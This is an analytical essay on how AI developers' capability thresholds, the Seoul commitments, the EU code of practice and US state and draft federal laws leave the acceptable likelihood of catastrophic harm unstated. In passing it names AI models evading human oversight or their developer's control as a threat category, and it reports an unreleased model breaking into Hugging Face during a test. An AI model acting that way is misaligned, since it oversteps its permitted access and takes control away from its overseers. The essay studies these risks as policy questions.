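# The risk that AI developers' capability thresholds implicitly accept

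## Capability thresholds and the risk levels behind them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit the severe harms that their models might cause. These harms include a terrorist making a biological weapon with a model's help, criminals using a model to attack critical infrastructure, and a model acting on its own and escaping human control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most safety frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the developer says that further safeguards are necessary. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published frameworks in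 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

A capability threshold describes a model, so describing the danger that the model creates requires separate terms. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-million chance of ten thousand deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single death both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths, though many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. A risk tolerance is the greatest likelihood of a harm of given severity that an organisation will accept, and a risk threshold is a risk tolerance written down as a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a general form for such a threshold, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic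 damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Some writers use "tolerance" and "threshold" as synonyms, but the distinction matters because an organisation can act on a tolerance for years without writing it down.

### The if-then rule

Developers use capability thresholds in conditional rules. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place; otherwise the developer delays release or further development until they are. Karnofsky (2024) gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Suppose a model can advise a malicious person interactively, as a human expert would, well enough to give that person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights,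 the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic published the first such policy by a major developer in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own thresholds.

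Part of the rule's appeal was that people could adopt it without agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous models would arrive, because it requires expensive safeguards only if the capability appears. METR and Karnofsky both recommend the rule for this reason. The same feature lets a developer adopt a threshold without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. Karnofsky's example states likelihoods only in words: the attacker has a "substantial" chance, the user fails "reliably", and the theft is "highly unlikely". If "substantial" means one in two, a model has to be a much better adviser before the rule applies than if it means one in twenty.

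To apply the rule, a developer must find out whether a model has the capability. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment that nobody could run. Researchers would give determined people with no relevant expertise basic equipment and the model, tell them to make the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group who had the equipment, textbooks and search engines but no model. The control group's situation is the baseline for judging the model's effect. The gap between the groups is the uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from using the model. Real tests are easier and cheaper. A developer might check whether a model answers difficult biology questions as well as a specialist does, and reason that a model that fails could hardly stand in for an expert adviser.

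Developers also leave a safety margin between the level at which they act and the level they consider dangerous. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods). It aimed for tests that would give warning a factor of six in effective compute before the level of real concern.

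### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish three kinds of limit by what they measure. Compute thresholds limit the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk and places stricter duties on its provider. Capability thresholds limit what the finished model can do. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm.

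Quantities closer to the harm are harder to measure. Anyone with the training records can count the operations used to train a model, and a company can forecast the count before training starts. But compute predicts capability only loosely, and capability is an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds only as a first filter, to identify models that need a closer look, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk thresholds would in theory be the ideal basis for the decision, because risk is what people care about, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis.

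They give three reasons for that judgement. AI has caused few severe incidents so far, so estimators have little data and must rely on modelling and expert opinion. Rare, very large events are hard to estimate in any field. And developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Both kinds of knowledge are needed to build a risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI model's capability to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, obtaining the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it, and somebody has to estimate the AI model's effect on each one.

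Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a provisional set of five tasks to show whether a model was beginning to be able to copy itself and survive without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, meaning three of the five. A company's staff can run such a test themselves and dispute the result afterwards. Capability tests have faults, since a model may do better with different prompts or extra tools, or may do well only because it met similar tasks in training. Still, Koessler and colleagues consider the results much less uncertain than any current estimate of risk, which helps explain why developers began with capability tests. The numbers in Anthropic's test, one in ten and one half, are rates of success at tasks, not probabilities of harm.

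### Accepting a risk without stating it

Decisions based on measures of capability instead of risk still involve risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a few decisions matter most, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and that a company necessarily accepts some level of risk when it goes ahead with one. In their hypothetical example, releasing a system could amount to accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor succeeds in acquiring a biological weapon by using the system's instructions. People are exposed to the risk, whatever its size, even if the company never calculated or discussed it.

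The example also shows how much a risk statement has to specify to be definite. A rise of 0.01% could mean 0.01 percentage points, which is one extra chance in ten thousand. It could also mean a relative rise, which would add only one chance in a million if the chance of such an acquisition had been 1% to begin with. Koessler and colleagues ask for absolute figures elsewhere in the paper for this reason, and observe that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The example also has no time period, and one in ten thousand each year is a looser limit than one in ten thousand over the whole time the system is on offer. The harm it describes is the acquisition of a weapon, so the number of deaths that would follow is unspecified too. The figure also describes marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, so it changes if the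 baseline does.

Early frameworks focused more on the severity of harm than on its likelihood. Anthropic's 2023 policy concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) similarly defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severe harm or death for many people. Both set a minimum size of harm for an outcome to count as severe or catastrophic, but Koessler and colleagues found no clear limit on the likelihood of such an outcome. In their reading, the companies seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how probable that was.

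Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explain in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind studies the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimal level of capability a model must have "to play a role in causing such harm". A model can contribute to harm through those paths only if it reaches this level. The procedure as they describe it does not include working out whether the chance of severe harm from a model above the threshold is one in ten or one in ten million.

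OpenAI's beta framework had the same gap. A model reached the "high" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if, for instance, it gave meaningfully improved help that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, to create such a threat. OpenAI's reason was that this would be a "major increase in accessibility", but that reason includes no estimate of how many of these people would try or how many would succeed. OpenAI also applied one rule to all four of its risk categories: it would release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The rule could therefore block a model's release for its help with weapons or for being as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and nothing in the framework ensured that the two thresholds carried similar levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that capability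 thresholds set without reference to risk may correspond to different levels of risk in different domains. OpenAI described its levels as "speculative" and expected to refine them.

Anthropic came closer to addressing likelihood. In an appendix to its 2023 policy, it planned to ask, for each kind of attack, who might attempt it, how likely that was and what the consequences would be, and then to identify the improvements in capability that would raise the risk "past an unacceptable threshold". That phrase presupposes a risk threshold, but the appendix gives no figure for it, and a few lines later Anthropic lists "what increase in risk is meaningful" among the subjects of fundamental uncertainty and disagreement. Elsewhere in the policy, the company promised not to deploy a model at its next safety level until thorough adversarial testing "finds no risk of catastrophe". Taken literally, that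 would be a tolerance of zero, but the detailed requirement was looser. Expert testers had to fail to obtain information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse", and the company's security had to make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely".

A capability threshold that leaves out likelihood can be too strict. Koessler and colleagues stress that a model may have the dangerous ability and still do no harm, because malicious people cannot get access to it or because society has strengthened its defences. Such a threshold can just as easily be too lenient. A model that falls short of it may give each would-be attacker only a little help, but if enough of them use it, the combined risk could exceed that of a more capable model used by a few. A developer that asks only whether the ability is present cannot tell which mistake it has made.

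Later documents refer more openly to acceptable risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company to safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels", and METR describes the purpose of all such frameworks in similar words. METR adds in a footnote that there is no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues propose that developers start with a risk threshold and use it to help set the capability thresholds, the reverse of the order the industry followed.

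Every existing threshold corresponds to some level of risk. A developer that releases a model just short of its threshold accepts whatever risk the model carries under ordinary safeguards. If the model is past the threshold, the developer accepts the residual risk that remains after it applies stronger safeguards. The developer's implicit risk tolerance is the level of risk that its threshold and safeguards allow, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Even if a company declines to state that level, its thresholds and safeguards help determine it, and outsiders can try to estimate it from them.

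## What "intolerable risk" means in the Seoul commitments and in law

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. This came close to a promise to state how much risk they would tolerate. Since then, the European Union has adopted a code of practice with criteria for acceptable risk, California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. The American texts give a number for how large a harm must be to count, but neither they nor the European code give a number for how likely that harm may be.

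### The Seoul commitments clause by clause

The commitments are voluntary. In paragraph I of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, the companies agree to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. None of the text's eight numbered paragraphs contains the word "likelihood" or "probability".

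The central promise is in Paragraph II, where each company commits to setting out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The signatories define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe", "adequately" or "intolerable", so each company can give those words its own meaning. The paragraph doesn't state who deems a risk intolerable, but it is fairly clear that the company does, because it sets the threshold and assesses whether a model has breached it. "Trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", give input on the thresholds, but nobody outside the company has to approve them.

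Two further requirements in paragraph II could reveal a company's risk tolerance. The company must explain how it decided on its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. If it had reasoned from a probability, an honest explanation would include that probability. But a company that had thought only about severity could describe a terrorist growing a pathogen with a model's help and meet both requirements without considering how often that would happen.

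Under paragraphs III and IV, a company commits to explain which safeguards will keep risks within its thresholds, and to continue development or deployment only if it judges that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. How much this promise limits a company depends on how it defines its thresholds. A note at the end of the document lets companies define them using model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. The only general condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

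Suppose one company sets a risk threshold: a model must not add more than one chance in 100,000 per year of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. A second company sets a capability threshold, which a model reaches if it can advise a novice on biological weapons as well as an expert could. Both thresholds fit the commitments. If the first company adds a filter that blocks most weapons questions, the risk falls, and the company can compare its new estimate with the limit. If the second company adds a filter, the underlying model knows as much as before, so the company needs another standard for how much protection is enough before it can say that residual risk is "below the threshold". The commitments offer only the word "adequately", so the company's risk tolerance lies in its judgement of what counts as adequate.

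Most companies had a practical reason to follow the second company, since risk is much harder to estimate than capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, takes that view in *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), though it accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to effects on society. The Seoul commitments allow for this difficulty, but they also allow a company that could estimate its risk to choose not to.

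The remaining paragraphs concern investment, internal governance and openness. Under paragraph VII, a company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share them with trusted actors. Under paragraph VIII, it explains "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance, so a company can comply by reporting that they take no part. In that case, the company alone judges its own product. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists conflicts of interest among the difficulties of setting thresholds, since companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or by accident, to stay below the thresholds.

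### The governments' plan for shared thresholds

The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the level of risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They aimed to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks were meaningfully assisting non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

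The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024), announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". This went further than the statement itself, in which the ministers committed only to an ambition to develop proposals. The release also quotes Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, as saying that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". Under that division of labour, governments would work out which dangers are serious, and each company would decide how much of a serious danger to accept.

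At the Paris summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought together people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. The OECD's account of the session describes no agreed threshold. Some participants thought the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power were a poor model for AI, because frontier systems are new, have little record of accidents and serve many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. Several participants raised the problem of translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds, which the second company in the example above would need to do. The organisers closed with open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus, and what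 should happen when a system crosses a threshold.

The 2025 survey on thresholds shows that the discussion was still general in August of that year. It recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify, that governments can enforce and that account for uncertainty. The legal texts that followed Seoul do not adopt any threshold agreed between the Seoul governments. In Europe and California, companies still define their own.

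### A severity definition and a rare catastrophe

In February 2025, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a definition for the undefined word. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls a risk intolerable if it threatens severe harm to people's safety and rights, their economic position and equality, or the values and norms of their society. Such harm may come from deliberate misuse, system failures, unintended chains of events or several failures at once. The definition is broad enough to cover discrimination and job losses as well as weapons. It requires the harm to be severe but does not specify a minimum severity or a likelihood.

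If a model adds one chance in 100,000 per year of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Under the definition this risk is intolerable, since ten million deaths are severe on any scale. It would be equally intolerable if the added chance were one in ten billion per year, which gives an expected toll of one death in a thousand years. Raman and colleagues also write that "Intolerable risks are absolute" and that they see no benefit that could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid such risks. Taken literally, this would rule out accepting even the smallest chance of a very large catastrophe, and a developer could hardly ever show that a capable model adds none.

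Raman and colleagues do not apply the definition that strictly. Elsewhere they recommend identifying intolerable levels of risk by combining estimates of likelihood and severity. An analyst using that method would put the pandemic in the highest severity band and then decide what likelihood is too high for that band. Raman and colleagues leave that figure to regulators, and their sample thresholds contain placeholders, such as a "z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios". They also say that giving novices knowledge about weapons might look tolerable if the chance of a successful attack were near zero, for instance because nobody could obtain the materials. For a harm of this size, "near zero" needs a number, because even a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing ten million people amounts to ten expected deaths a year.

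Raman and colleagues' recommended threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons avoids the calculation. A model crosses it if it is "substantially more useful" for malicious weapons work than sources such as the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals, where "substantial" means more than detectable. A developer can test for this, but the result would be the same whether the model added one chance in 100 of the pandemic or one in 100,000. They defend this kind of threshold as "good, not perfect", arguing that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield a very wide range instead of a line, and that it is better to set conservative limits in the meantime. That is a reasonable case for acting on capabilities, but it still tolerates some added risk, because they also want thresholds high enough that small, merely detectable improvements do not count as intolerable.

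Their definition is best read as a list of outcomes that should have a limit, which has yet to be set. They do not think industry should set that limit alone, because the public and the companies may be willing to accept very different levels of risk. In support, they cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues (2024), in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

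### Acceptable risk in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice offers a voluntary way to comply with them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows a company to proceed with a model only if it determines that the "systemic" risks are "acceptable", whereas the Seoul commitments use the word "intolerable".

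The code goes further than the Seoul commitments on likelihood. Measure 3.4 requires a company to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk it identifies, but the estimates can be in words. One example in the measure is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" against "impact: high", and another gives blank ranges of percentages and euros to fill in. The pandemic with one added chance in 100,000 per year would probably count as unlikely with a high impact. The same pandemic at one in 1,000 might too, though its expected toll is a hundred times larger.

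Under Measure 4.1, a company uses measurable tiers to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It defines the tiers in terms of model capabilities and "may additionally" use the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. The company describes how it will use the tiers in its decision and justifies why this ensures that the risk is acceptable. It also adds a safety margin in case tests missed some abilities, the model improves after testing, or users find a way round the safeguards. It must consider its probability estimate in the decision but need not set a limit for it.

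This leaves the standard close to circular. A company that treats everything below its third tier as acceptable will find every model below that tier acceptable, and the measure provides no outside figure, in deaths, euros or probability, against which to check the tier. The check comes from the regulator, the EU's AI Office. A company gives the office an unredacted copy of its framework and, before it puts a model on the market, reports in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and under what conditions the reasoning would fail. An official could then ask what "unlikely" means. The code also obliges companies to forecast when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. It allows them to give this forecast as a probability distribution, but it does not require a limit on the probability of harm.

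The company's obligations here are firmer than under the Seoul commitments. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must take appropriate measures before it proceeds, which can mean withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

### Severity floors in American law

American legislators, by contrast, have put figures on severity. The table compares California's SB 53, two versions of New York's RAISE Act and the draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress.

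| Text | Severity floor | Words that bear on likelihood | What the text requires or allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | "foreseeable and material" risk | Large developers publish and follow their own frameworks |
| RAISE Act, original version | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | harm as a "probable consequence" | Developers write and follow safety protocols |
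| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Large developers publish frameworks |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "foreseeable" and "imminent" risk | Government may ask a judge to suspend a model |

California's floor is far below the thousands of deaths that Anthropic considered in its 2023 policy. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must also occur in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a person committed them; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law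 excludes harms that accumulate across incidents. If a model contributed to a thousand separate attacks that each killed ten people, ten thousand people would die, but no incident would reach the floor.

The act defines twelve terms, but not "foreseeable" or "material." A pandemic with an added chance of one in 100,000 per year is foreseeable in the sense that experts have foreseen it. Whether the risk is also material could depend on the small chance or on the ten million deaths, and the act has no rule for weighing one against the other. A model that would almost certainly contribute to a single cyberattack killing 100 people within the year has the same expected death toll, but that risk would fall under the definition with little dispute.

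In practice the developer answers the question first. Its framework must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models "that could pose a catastrophic risk". The act requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and prohibits materially false statements about its compliance, but it sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the act covers, but the act does not require the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

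New York's original RAISE Act set a different standard, requiring the protocols to address "critical harm", which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes as starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill also had a narrower liability standard than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Of all the likelihood words in these laws, "probable" came closest to a number, since it ordinarily suggests more likely than not. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a pandemic would be alarming, but few people would call the pandemic probable.

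Legislators then brought the act into line with California's law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced the safety protocol with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer handles thresholds for catastrophic risk. Both states now use the same definition of that risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The change halved the minimum number of casualties and replaced "probable" with the looser "foreseeable and material", so New York's definition now covers smaller harms and, on a plain reading, less likely ones.

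Anthropic's draft bill uses the severity floor for a stronger purpose, suspending models. Politico reported on the bill on 16 October 2026, and a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, added Anthropic's statement that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, which leaves out the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in California's list. Independent evaluators would assess the companies and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours.

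PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a model with a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would fall below the floor. That would be true even if the damage were certain. The word "imminent" excludes more risks, because it refers more to how soon a harm will happen than to how probable it is over a longer period. A model that added a one-in-a-hundred chance of the ten-million-death pandemic every year would have an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year, yet a judge could find on any given day that no attack was imminent. A planned cyberattack likely to cause $1.1 billion in damage next week would easily qualify.

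One argument for such a narrow trigger is that suspending a product many people and businesses use is drastic, and a government that could get a court order to do so based on a speculative estimate might seek one for bad reasons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The developer's own safety framework, which the draft would still require, would then be the main protection against a risk that is large and persistent but never imminent.

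## What developers' frameworks say and leave out

The Seoul commitments and the laws that followed leave each company to define its own thresholds, so how much risk is accepted depends on the companies' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe the capabilities that worry them in some detail. OpenAI and xAI state how many deaths or how much damage makes a harm severe. None of the five companies attaches a probability of harm to a threshold.

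### The versions in force

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so often in 2026 that press reports disagree about which version is current. Its website lists version 3.0 from 24 February, 3.1 from 2 April, 3.2 from 29 April and 3.3 from 26 May. Anthropic replaced 3.3 with 3.4 on 8 July.

OpenAI's published framework is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced the decision to two events. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and OpenAI had found that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold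 for cyberattacks.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at the Critical level under the existing framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of development but announces no new thresholds. The April 2025 wording therefore remains the company's public account of how much capability is too much.

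METR compared the other developers' thresholds in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed their wording since. The table lists the five developers' biological and cyber thresholds, and the word in each whose interpretation determines how much risk the threshold allows.

| Developer and version | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | Word that carries the tolerance | Severity floor | Likelihood of harm |
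|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons | None | "significantly" | No number; "catastrophic" in its plain meaning | No figure; "significantly more likely" |
| OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Model "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations | "meaningful", then "sufficiently" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure; "significantly increased likelihood" |
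| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (wording as of December 2025) | Uplift that leads to additional "expected harm at severe scale" | Cyber is one of five risk domains | "severe" | "Severe scale", without a number | No figure; "expected harm" |
| Meta (wording as of December 2025) | Small groups of low or moderate skill can "consistently execute" complex laboratory work | Automated "end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected corporate network | "uniquely enable" | Named outcomes, without a number | No figure |
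| xAI (August 2025) | Covers such weapons under "malicious use" | Covers cyber weapons under "malicious use" | "may utilize" | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No figure |

### How large a harm has to be

The two numerical floors are far apart. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would be fifty times xAI's floor but well below OpenAI's. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. That is a sensible reason for having a floor, but the floor also means that the framework's requirements don't apply to a model that makes $50 billion attacks more likely unless the same capability could also lead to larger ones.

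Anthropic's policy no longer has a numerical minimum. The 2023 version referred to thousands of deaths, but version 3.4 uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 5,000 people clearly met the earlier definition, but whether it meets the current one depends on how broadly the reader interprets "such as". For novel weapons, which specialists would have to design from scratch, a footnote sets the benchmark at consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

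Both companies keep the legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. Anthropic says that it handles statutory thresholds such as California's in its compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to show how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. In it, the company notes that its Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". California's floor of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries therefore determines what a company must report about its methods, but the company can use a much higher floor, or none, in the policy it calls the foundation of its approach.

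### Anthropic's two uses of "significantly"

Version 3.4 pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and more ambitious safeguards it recommends to the whole industry. A model reaches the first biological threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic then recommends that the developer make a strong argument that neither using its products nor stealing the model's weights will make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

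The same adverb therefore sets both the point at which safeguards become necessary and how much risk may remain once they are in place. Both limits are tight if a reader takes it to mean a doubling of the danger, and loose if a reader takes it to mean a tenfold increase. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic does use numbers. A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In a footnote's example, a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold increase. The threshold for novel weapons refers to a team with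 millions of dollars and to skills that perhaps hundreds of specialists have. These figures make the capabilities easier to recognise, but they don't measure how likely a disaster would be once a model had them.

Such an estimate might appear in Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports. For each kind of threat, the company promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" after safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. In its summary of version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the reports "quantify risk", but the policy itself does not require a numerical estimate or set a maximum level of risk. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. In practice, their judgement on each occasion determines how much risk the company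 accepts, and that amount can rise if they expect larger benefits.

Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks. The omission is odd because the company's draft federal bill treats a cyberattack as one of three dangers serious enough for a judge to suspend a model. Anthropic can still assess cyberattacks in its Risk Reports, which must cover at least the threats in the table, but there is no threshold from which to infer how much of that risk the company accepts.

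### OpenAI's "meaningful" and "sufficiently"

OpenAI tracks three categories of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A danger must meet five tests to be added. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must exceed a minimum severity, be impossible with the tools of about 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Only the plausible-path test concerns likelihood, so a one-in-ten danger and a one-in-a-billion danger could both pass.

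Each category has a High threshold, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also needs them during development. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can give "meaningful" assistance to novices. OpenAI describes the resulting danger as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known agents, but does not state the size of the increase or the level it starts from.

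Once a model is past the threshold, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Read strictly, "minimize" would mean cutting the risk as far as possible, but "sufficiently" removes most of that requirement. The company says that it evaluates how likely severe harm would be with its safeguards in place, so it evidently forms some view of the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on an online forum, says that the passages on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, which makes the framework less of a commitment. As with Anthropic, people inside the company decide what is sufficient. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

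OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe feats that a tester could try to reproduce, and they use no adjective as obviously vague as "meaningful". A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by attacking "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish without help. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI is less precise about the danger. It says that removing bottlenecks "may upset" the balance between attackers and defenders, but does not estimate how often this would lead to harm that meets its own minimum for severe harm.

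Astra showed how much depends on the unstated standard. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not define that standard, so the halt ends when OpenAI decides what it is. The company's newer practice of writing safety cases has the same problem. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk, and its conclusion has no definite meaning until someone decides what risk is acceptable.

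### Other developers' wording

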